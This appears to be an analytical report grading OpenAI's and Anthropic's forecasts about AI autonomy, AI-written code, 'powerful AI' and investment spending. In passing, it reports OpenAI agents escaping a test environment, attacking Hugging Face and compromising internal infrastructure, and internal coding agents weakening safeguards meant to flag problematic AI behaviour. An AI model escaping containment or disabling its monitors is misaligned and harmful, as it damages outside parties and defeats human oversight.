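A larger gap is that the definition covers tasks of "a few days", or at least 16 working hours, while the longest tasks in these figures take a person eight hours. In October the unassisted rate fell by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%, when task length doubled. If it fell by a quarter with each further doubling, it would be about 20% for tasks of 16 to 32 hours. This is only a guess from two data points, but it suggests that OpenAI's agents could finish some multi-day tasks alone and would fail at most.

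That may still satisfy the definition, which allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. But it is a much weaker result than Pachocki's remarks in October 2025 might have suggested. He said models could already do tasks that take people about five hours, citing their results in a programming olympiad. A year later, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of real research tasks of about that length without help. Research tasks often lack the precise question and quick way to check the answer that competition problems have.

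Researchers who spoke to the company for the November report described a similar limit. They complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September, they credited those ideas to people. They also said Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead of AI in ideas.

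### A company that grades its own work

The main objection to the September announcement, made in Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), is that OpenAI chose the goal, decided what it meant, and measured and graded the results itself. No outsider can inspect the tasks or rerun the classifier. OpenAI also had a lot to gain from success. In the livestream where it announced the goal, it disclosed about $1.4 trillion in commitments for data centres, which it can pay for only if its revenue grows enormously. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay for businesses, soon repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what agents make possible.

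In OpenAI's defence, it named the month eleven months ahead, so reaching October 2026 without an intern would have been embarrassing, even after so much hedging. It also published figures that weaken its own case, including the high rate of human intervention, and warned that research as a whole was unlikely to speed up as much as the individual measures suggested. Few of the companies in the earlier sections released anything comparable. Tesla, for example, gave dates for driverless cars year after year without publishing the data outsiders needed to judge how close it was.

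This defence is a better reason to trust the data than to trust the grade. Because the definition was so loose, OpenAI could probably have announced success with much weaker agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of announcing success was 0.95 if its agents could usually finish multi-day tasks, and 0.7 if they could usually finish only tasks of a few hours. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so the announcement would raise a 50% estimate that the agents could usually finish multi-day tasks to only 58%. The intervention figure deserves more weight, since a company trying to exaggerate its agents' independence would have left it out.

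Even the unfavourable figures may serve OpenAI, however, because data that make its agents look dependent on people also make the company look in control of them. OpenAI had good reason to want that impression in September 2026, as its agents had attacked another company that summer. An assessor can believe that people still intervene often and also recognise that OpenAI had a motive for saying so.

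The November survey is weaker evidence of the agents' value than it may seem, because the choice was hypothetical. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, but nobody had to dismiss anyone.

Gear Live proposes watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before, a test that doesn't depend on the company's internal measurements. This would work well if OpenAI released every model as soon as it was ready.

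### How safety work moved the schedule

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its isolated training environments. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

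OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Some training of Astra-class models continued. Up to 6 August, most of this training, measured by chips used, was meant to test improvements in safety and security.

OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous category in the company's safety framework. It required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

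These percentages imply that training fell by roughly 2% overall. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing before the restriction, they lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. That was a 17.2% rise, so the other models must have started with about 290. The total therefore fell from about 390 units to 381. The restriction changed which models OpenAI trained much more than how much training it did, so an assessor shouldn't assume that restricting a company's most dangerous model slows its research as much as it slows that model's training.

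OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, partly because the company moved staff to it after the Hugging Face incident.

None of this delayed the roadmap for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September and said a few days later that it had met its intern goal. The effect on the next model was larger, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

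### Launch dates and capability dates

Pausing training delays a capability, but shelving a trained model delays only its launch, because the capability already exists inside the company. A capability must therefore exist by its launch date but may have appeared much earlier. Someone applying Gear Live's test in October 2026 would have found no new Astra model and might have concluded that research was slowing down, even though OpenAI had a new model and had decided not to release it.

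OpenAI's internal models may have been only slightly ahead of its public ones in 2025. When a viewer of the October livestream asked how far ahead they were, Pachocki replied that the company hadn't been "withholding something extremely crazy". A year later, OpenAI had a shelved model and an internal one that had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

The models a company withholds for safety reasons are also the ones that matter most for assessing risk. If OpenAI releases its well-behaved models promptly and holds back those that are unusually capable or hard to control, launch dates will accurately indicate when it developed harmless systems but will be late for dangerous ones. Adjusting every date by a fixed number of months can't correct this, because the delay depends on how dangerous the model is.

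OpenAI never launched the research intern publicly. Its users are OpenAI's staff, who benefit from agents before customers can buy them. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink suggests that early access and large computing budgets could help leading labs extend their lead. Risks can also appear inside the company first. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

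Whether OpenAI meets its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 now depends on its decisions as well as its technology. In an essay published alongside the September account, Pachocki wrote that he expected progress in AI to be "increasingly" limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It also says it will slow or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough.

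Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, the forecast would count as correct if the automated researcher arrived between about July 2027 and December 2028. If OpenAI hasn't announced one by then, outsiders will need to know whether it couldn't build one, chose to wait, or was already using one internally.

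## Anthropic's forecasts from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has set target dates for a system it intends to build. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also told the US government when it expects AI to match Nobel Prize winners. As of November 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, knew of no other AI company with an official date for anything like AGI.

Anthropic's earliest forecast, from a 2023 pitch to investors, is too vague to grade properly. Its 2025 forecast about code is much easier to grade, but graders must first decide whose code it covered.

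### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic fundraising document. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the time, which would require spending $1 billion within 18 months. Anthropic told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

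Nobody can check "ten times more capable" without a unit, and a claim that contains both "could" and "begin" is hard to prove wrong. A generous reading is that automation would be under way by about 2026, which is right for programming but premature for the economy as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. Even if each dollar of that revenue replaced ten dollars of wages, Anthropic would have automated less than 1% of paid work.

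No one can judge the claim about catching up until later models appear. In the interview, Patel said that the leading companies were still overtaking one another every few months. Amodei replied that the advantage from using AI to build AI had been too small to notice until recently but was now growing.

### The chart of February 2025

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, a launch announcement from February 2025, ended with a chart of Claude's past and future. In the chart, Claude was an assistant in 2024 and would be a collaborator in 2025, doing hours of independent work at an expert's level. By 2027 it would be a pioneer that finds "breakthrough solutions to challenging problems" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model and Claude Code*).

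The forecast for 2025 was only partly right. In early testing, Claude Code had finished tasks in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more, which is short of the forecast "hours". By January 2026 some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code themselves, so "collaborator" was a fair description for programming. Cowork, the company's agent for other office work, launched only that month.

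The stage that the chart forecast for 2027 came early. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. He guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge's help doesn't count against the forecast, which was for breakthroughs and didn't require Claude to make them alone.

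### 90% of whose code?

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Whether these forecasts came true depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't specify.

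| Code counted | AI's share in autumn 2025 | AI's share in 2026 | Verdict at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | About 50% | More than 80% in May | Missed |
| Anthropic's code including scripts and experiments | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | More than 90% by mid-year | Close, possibly right |
| Code at Anthropic and OpenAI together | At most 75%, if both wrote equal amounts | 100% for some leading engineers in January | Missed, on equal weights |
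| Code by all programmers | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in production | Would have to quadruple to reach 90% in production | Missed by a wide margin |

The autumn figures for Anthropic are estimates from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws on public remarks and private conversations with staff. A minority of teams had reached 90% by then. If AI wrote half of Anthropic's code, the average for Anthropic and OpenAI would have been only 75% even if AI wrote all of OpenAI's. The 2026 figure for the two companies comes from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, and describes individuals who were presumably among the keenest users.

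The figures for all programmers are the weakest, because The Information got them by asking Claude to grade the forecast from industry surveys. Claude gave it an F, and the grade would be the same even if the estimates were off by a factor of two. By contrast, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, said AI had written at least 95% of the code at roughly a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group. Judged by those companies alone, the forecast would have seemed true at about the time Amodei made it.

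Fye's 30% rule would extend a six-month deadline by less than two months, to early November 2025, when the AI-written share of merged code at Anthropic was still far below 90%. In October 2025, Redwood guessed that the share would reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the share had been "more than 80%" in May, with one month of that range left. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, published that January, gave a range of 70–90%, but this covered code written "with Claude Code assistance", which can include code that a person mostly wrote.

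Amodei's forecast was poor for September but good for the following year, and he foresaw a rise in AI-written code that most people would have missed. Before Claude Code's launch in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code, according to The Decoder. A forecast of no change would have been about 47 percentage points too low in October 2025, when Amodei's was about 40 points too high. By May 2026, the no-change forecast would have been off by more than 75 points and Amodei's by less than 10.

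Amodei was less careful in assessing the forecast. In October 2025 he told Salesforce's Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams". Redwood blames Amodei more than the journalists who repeated his first remark. In the interview with Patel, Amodei still said that what he had forecast "happened at Anthropic", but he called the share of code a very weak criterion.

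The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity. Patel observed that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, could also be said to write all the lines of software. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In January it had reported a 67% rise in the number of code changes merged per engineer. Early in the year, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up the work by 15–20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months before.

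The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure autonomous deployment. If engineers review every change before merging it, AI can write all of a company's code without taking any consequential action unapproved. Amodei said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether the design was secure.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan four days before the think-tank event. In that submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI systems to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". At the think tank, Amodei gave two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70 or 80% confidence.

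These versions can be proved wrong at different times. The website's date will have passed by the middle of 2027, and the promise about the administration runs until 2029. The version that says "could emerge as soon as" can never be proved wrong, because it gives only an earliest date.

Anthropic's definition has four elements, and the forecast covers AI from any company.

| Element | December 2026 | Main reason |
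|---|---|---|
| Intellect that matches or exceeds a Nobel winner's in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | Partly met | Met in mathematics, but not shown for most disciplines |
| Ability to use every interface a person has for digital work | Met | Agents can see a screen, click, type and browse, and AI models can produce sound and video |
| Autonomous work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a capable employee would | Partly met | Agents can run this long, but often fail or need help |
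| Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Partly met | AI helps direct some robots, but far from all such equipment |

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet any equivalent standard. Such a proof is weaker evidence about AI's ability in other disciplines. Amodei told Patel that the remaining doubt concerned work that is hard to verify, such as the discovery of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A proof that a computer can check line by line is easy to verify, and Amodei already expected AI to succeed at such work. The proof should therefore raise confidence in AI's mathematics a great deal and in its biology much less.

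The mark for interfaces is the most generous. Amodei recalled that Claude scored about 15% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, when Anthropic first released computer use, and 65–70% by early 2026, but he thought unreliability was still holding back deployment. A grader who required the reliability of an office worker would mark this element "partly met".

How well agents handle long tasks depends largely on whether length is measured by the time the agent works or the time a person would need. An agent can already work for days. But OpenAI's November report showed that its agents failed or needed help on most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A highly capable employee would do much better.

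The four elements also omit a detail from *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 Amodei essay that the submission cites: powerful AI runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. From the essay's fuller description, Redwood Research inferred that powerful AI could do three things: conduct AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work of most scientific organisations, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will consider the forecast wrong. In November 2025 it put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

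Redwood also worked backwards from March 2027 to determine what would have to happen in 2026. By September, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a good engineer many months, and by December it would do virtually all research engineering at an AI company. OpenAI's figures are for a different company's agents and a different mix of tasks, but they are so far below this that the forecast can now come true only if progress over the next few months is extraordinary. The forecasts in Amodei's essay and on the website were probably too early. It is still unclear whether they were off by one year or five, but the progress in mathematics makes the shorter delay easier to believe than it was when Redwood wrote.

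### Which product would matter

Anthropic's launches show how well it understood its market. On 22 October 2024 it released a public test of computer use, in which Claude operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. On 24 February 2025 it announced a limited preview of Claude Code alongside a new model, according to its product page *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*.

Claude Code, the second product, became the more important one. PitchBook (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of coding by businesses at 54%. Computer use took much longer to reach ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that subscribers could not let Claude operate their own desktops until March 2026, 17 months after the public test began, and that the feature was still a preview.

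Little suggests that Anthropic foresaw this. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Amodei said of the company's early days, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money." The 2023 pitch mentioned assistants that would answer emails, do research and produce art and books. Amodei admitted to Patel that "the specific direction of code" might not have been predictable. Claude Code began as an internal tool. Around the start of 2025, Amodei thought models could noticeably speed up Anthropic's own research, and he encouraged staff to experiment. When the tool spread quickly among them, he decided to sell it.

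This was good observation more than foresight, but it gave Anthropic an advantage over outside forecasters, who could not see hundreds of programmers adopting the tool. The advantage is narrow because an AI company employs many programmers. Its staff will notice early when an agent becomes useful for programming, but may not notice when one becomes useful to an accountant.

Anthropic's later launches moved towards work with less supervision. It added scheduled tasks to Cowork in February 2026, and from July Cowork's agents could keep working after the user closed the laptop. Also in July, Claude gained tools to send email through Microsoft 365, three years after investors heard about assistants that answer emails. In October Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, which it calls "a proactive agent". These launches fit the direction of the 2025 chart, but launch notes don't show how often users let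 the agents act unchecked.

### Promotion or inside knowledge

All four forecasts were useful to Anthropic. The first helped it raise money, and the chart helped sell a model. The submission to the White House asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and both requests seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. In June 2026, while preparing to go public, the company urged an industry-wide pause in AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that a pause would affect, said AI leaders who issue such warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to a Fortune (2026) headline.

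But a company that sincerely expected powerful AI by 2027 would have asked for the same export controls and power stations. The requests are about equally likely whether or not the forecast was sincere, so they are very weak evidence either way.

Anthropic's errors are more informative, and they include both an underestimate and an overestimate. Early in 2025 it aimed for revenue of up to $34.5 billion by 2027, and its annualised revenue had passed that by May 2026. A company that simply exaggerated to investors would not have aimed so low. Amodei's code forecast is harder to defend, because he was 40 points too high about his own company only a few months ahead, where inside knowledge should help most. He then described the result as true when Anthropic could have measured it.

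Patel also objected that Anthropic was buying less computing power than it would if it believed its own forecast. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two in advance. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 and earned only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. Powerful AI might exist in one or two years, but he could imagine the revenue taking up to five more. Patel replied that the owner of "a country of geniuses" need not wait for customers, since it could set the geniuses to work on AI research or on companies of their own. Amodei thought that adding still more computing would bring diminishing returns.

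Amodei's answer is coherent, and it means that Anthropic's spending is mostly evidence of what it expects to earn. Still, some of the caution was about the technology. Amodei called one to three years "a hunch", more like a 50/50 bet, which is much weaker than "we expect".

A longer list of forecasts with fixed criteria would provide better evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. If Anthropic's errors on capability were nearly always in the direction that helps it raise money or win a policy argument, that would support the first reading, because informed and honest forecasters should also be too cautious fairly often. It would also help if outside evaluators with access to unreleased models recorded what those models could do on the day of each forecast. Their records could show whether Amodei's optimism rises when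 the internal models improve or when the company needs money. Statements that carry legal penalties if false, such as those in Anthropic's securities filing, are worth comparing with its website for the same reason.

The first clear test will probably come in July 2027. In 2025, Redwood worried that Anthropic would admit a missed forecast late or not at all. If AI still can't do Anthropic's research without people by July 2027, and Anthropic promptly admits the miss, that would support the view that the company reports what it believes. If it loosens its definition of "powerful" instead, that would support Huang's view.

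## Investment, revenue projections and asset prices

Investment is evidence about future AI autonomy in two ways. The amount a company spends on data centres, such as $200 billion in a year, is a rough guide to what it expects to earn from them. The data centres also hold the chips that will train and run the next AI agents. Those chips work just as well if the company has overestimated demand, so the amount spent is informative even to someone who doubts the company's forecasts.

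### From dollars to agents

Under the cost assumptions in a Goldman Sachs forecast of AI spending, a billion dollars pays for about 7,000 Nvidia chips, including the data centre and power supply they need. The forecast assumes $80,500 for a chip and its share of a server, $15 million per megawatt for the data centre, and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. Each chip draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overheads, so the data centre costs about $54,000 per chip and the power supply $9,000, for a total of roughly $140,000 per chip.

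Some of this money will take years to produce any computing power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of spending by the largest companies, reports that Meta will start leasing a new data centre in Texas in 2028 and one in Louisiana in 2029. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. An assessor estimating what agents will be able to do in 2027 should look mainly at what companies spent in 2025 and 2026, since many of the contracts they are signing now will have no effect until after 2027.

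Some of the money is not spent on AI. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division and the rest to its retail and other businesses. Scarcity also raises prices, so part of any increase in spending buys no extra computing.

AI companies divide their computing between building models and running them for customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. So about 80% of this spending went towards future models.

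The last step, from computing to capability, is the hardest to predict. A model's prediction error during training falls by a regular formula as developers use more computing:

error ∝ computing^(−α)

Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the scaling exponent α was about 0.05 for language models, so ten times the computing would cut the error by 11%. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the link between this error and general intelligence is unclear, and nobody has a formula for converting the error into the chance that an agent will pay the right invoice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe the data centres as a bet that computing will remain important. They think progress could slow by 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

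Spending is only one source of growth in computing. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, much faster than spending is growing now. The difference has to come from better chips and from training a single model on more of them for longer.

### The sums in late 2026

The largest cloud and internet companies spent roughly $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Fortune (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. They spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter. The total rises to up to $828 billion if SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, is added, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

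Commitments for future years are larger still. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in total. Alphabet alone has promised over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

Adding up every figure of this kind can count the same spending twice. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business for computing. Those companies will spend some of that money on data centres and chips, which they may already have listed among their own commitments. The same building can appear in the accounts of both the company that builds it and the company that rents it.

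### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic published its first full accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the previous three months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than under its long-term deals.

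Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. These notes count as debt, and their value rose as the company became more valuable. Most of the loss therefore reflects investors' growing optimism about Anthropic.

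Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It has to spend $70 billion of this within twelve months, slightly more than the $68 billion of revenue it would bring in over a year at last quarter's rate. As of June, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business, and many can leave with little or no notice.

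The total is an imprecise measure of what Anthropic would lose if the company turned out to be wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes a further $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments that the total leaves out. But some contracts are easy to end. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion, but InterCapital reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore firmly committed to less than $4 billion of that deal.

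These commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic expects its revenue to keep growing quickly, but that revenue could come from agents that need a programmer to check every change. The filing's business plan is more relevant to autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If this interpretation is right, Anthropic is relying on autonomy in its own research, regardless of how much autonomy its customers allow.

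### Did anyone foresee the spending?

Analysts underestimated growth in the companies' capital expenditure in both 2024 and 2025. Their average forecast at the start of each year implied growth of about 20%, but spending grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs. The companies' latest plans for 2026 come to about $730 billion.

| When | Who | Forecast for 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
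| Start of 2025 | Analysts | About $314 billion | −57% |
| Late 2025 | Analysts | About $518 billion | −29% |
| January 2026, before annual results | Analysts | About $540 billion | −26% |
| January 2026 | The companies, with an estimate for Microsoft | At least $640 billion | −12% |
| After annual results | Analysts | $667 billion | −9% |

Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* gives the first two figures, Finviz's *AI Overdrive* gives the third and fifth, and Fitzgerald gives the companies' own plans. The figures cover slightly different groups of companies, but the differences are too small to explain an error of 57%. Someone who used analysts' January 2025 forecasts to predict AI companies' computing capacity would have assumed less than half of this year's spending.

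Even the companies underestimated their own spending. Assuming that spending would grow by 70% in 2026, as it did in 2025, would have given $680 billion, which is more accurate than any forecast in the table. Goldman Sachs strategists predicted in January that spending would exceed the average forecast but that its growth would slow. Spending did exceed the average forecast, but in the third quarter it was 84% higher than a year earlier, compared with 70% growth in 2025.

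Analysts' spending estimates have consistently been too low, but adding a third to their current estimates for 2027 could overcorrect, because they have already raised them a great deal. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that the 2027 estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The adjustment would also greatly overestimate spending in the year the boom ended. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from their operations after capital expenditure, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. If spending keeps growing faster than the businesses that pay for it, the companies will have to borrow more, and how long the boom lasts will depend partly on whether lenders keep funding it.

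### What the companies told investors about revenue

The two leading AI companies also underestimated their revenue. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025. Actual revenue was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so the projection was 11% too low. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion.

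Anthropic's error was far larger. In early 2025 its most optimistic projection for 2027 revenue was $34.5 billion, but it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its short-range projections were closer. According to Augment Pulse, it told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The revenue projection was 6% too low and the profit projection 43% too low. Anthropic also warned that later quarters might not be profitable, and the third quarter was not profitable.

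A company has reason to be careful with its revenue projections, because investors who relied on them will notice within a year if it misses them. But these are two of the most successful start-ups in history, and people study their projections because they succeeded. Adept, which was less successful, presumably also showed investors projections of rising revenue.

Projections of revenue from agents are harder to check. In April 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI forecast $125 billion of revenue in 2029, including about $29 billion from agents. Nobody can check this forecast for three years, and even then the result will depend on how OpenAI divides ChatGPT subscription revenue between the chatbot and Codex.

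Anthropic's revenue tracks agent use more closely, because about 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. An agent that works for six hours costs its user more than a chatbot that answers one question. But the bill is the same whether or not a person approved each step, and it can fall while use rises. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

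### Money at stake, and the fear of missing out

Sarma and colleagues argue for treating investment as an implicit forecast. They think the money at stake sets the present boom apart from earlier ones. They compare it with the 1980s, when the most ambitious AI project, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. When RAND made the comparison, the large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year.

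Comparing AI investment with earlier technology booms is more useful than comparing it with a single project, which exaggerates the contrast because AI is a whole industry. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to be 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027, while investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5%. By that measure the AI boom is large but not unusual, and some of the earlier booms ruined their investors.

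Anthropic's dealings with Alphabet illustrate RAND's warning about circularity. Anthropic forecasts powerful AI and orders computing from Alphabet. Alphabet then commits to more data centres, which analysts take as a sign of strong demand. Their optimism helps Anthropic sell shares, and the company can use the proceeds to order more computing. Alphabet also has its own reasons to invest, so its spending is partly independent of Anthropic's forecast.

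The fear of falling behind a rival has a different effect, which a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres. If highly autonomous agents arrive and it hasn't invested, it will lose existing business worth $1 trillion. If they don't arrive, the data centres are worthless. It makes sense to invest whenever

probability of such agents > cost of investing ÷ loss avoided

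which here is 10%. If the company could recover half its money by renting out the chips for other work, the threshold would fall to about 5%. So an investment of this size can come from an executive who thinks autonomous agents will probably never arrive. The spending rules out a belief that they are nearly impossible, but it can't distinguish an executive who gives them a 15% chance from one who gives them 90%.

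### Why a filing differs from an interview

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares registered through Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) can sue if the document misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care, so lawyers for several parties check every sentence.

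Investors can also sue for fraud over an interview, but they have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts dismiss vague optimism as puffery, as happened in the case over Elon Musk's promises of self-driving cars.

Forecasts have extra legal protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields public companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the companies label the statements as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, so it didn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic could still rely on an older doctrine under which courts excuse forecasts that come with specific warnings. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, the Supreme Court also held that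 a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Now that Anthropic is a public company, the safe harbour can cover the forecasts in its quarterly reports.

These rules make a filing very good evidence about the past. Press reports had put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and the filed figure was $16.96 billion. A filing is less useful as evidence about the future, because the law punishes a company for promising too much but hardly ever for warning too much. Anthropic's prediction that its growth rate will decline is therefore weak evidence that managers expect a slowdown. Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down the dangers of AI and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but one would also expect this from a document that lawyers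 wrote for investors.

### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, partly because of a false statistic. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, claimed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a 1998 report. Traffic had briefly grown that fast around 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was doubling only about once a year.

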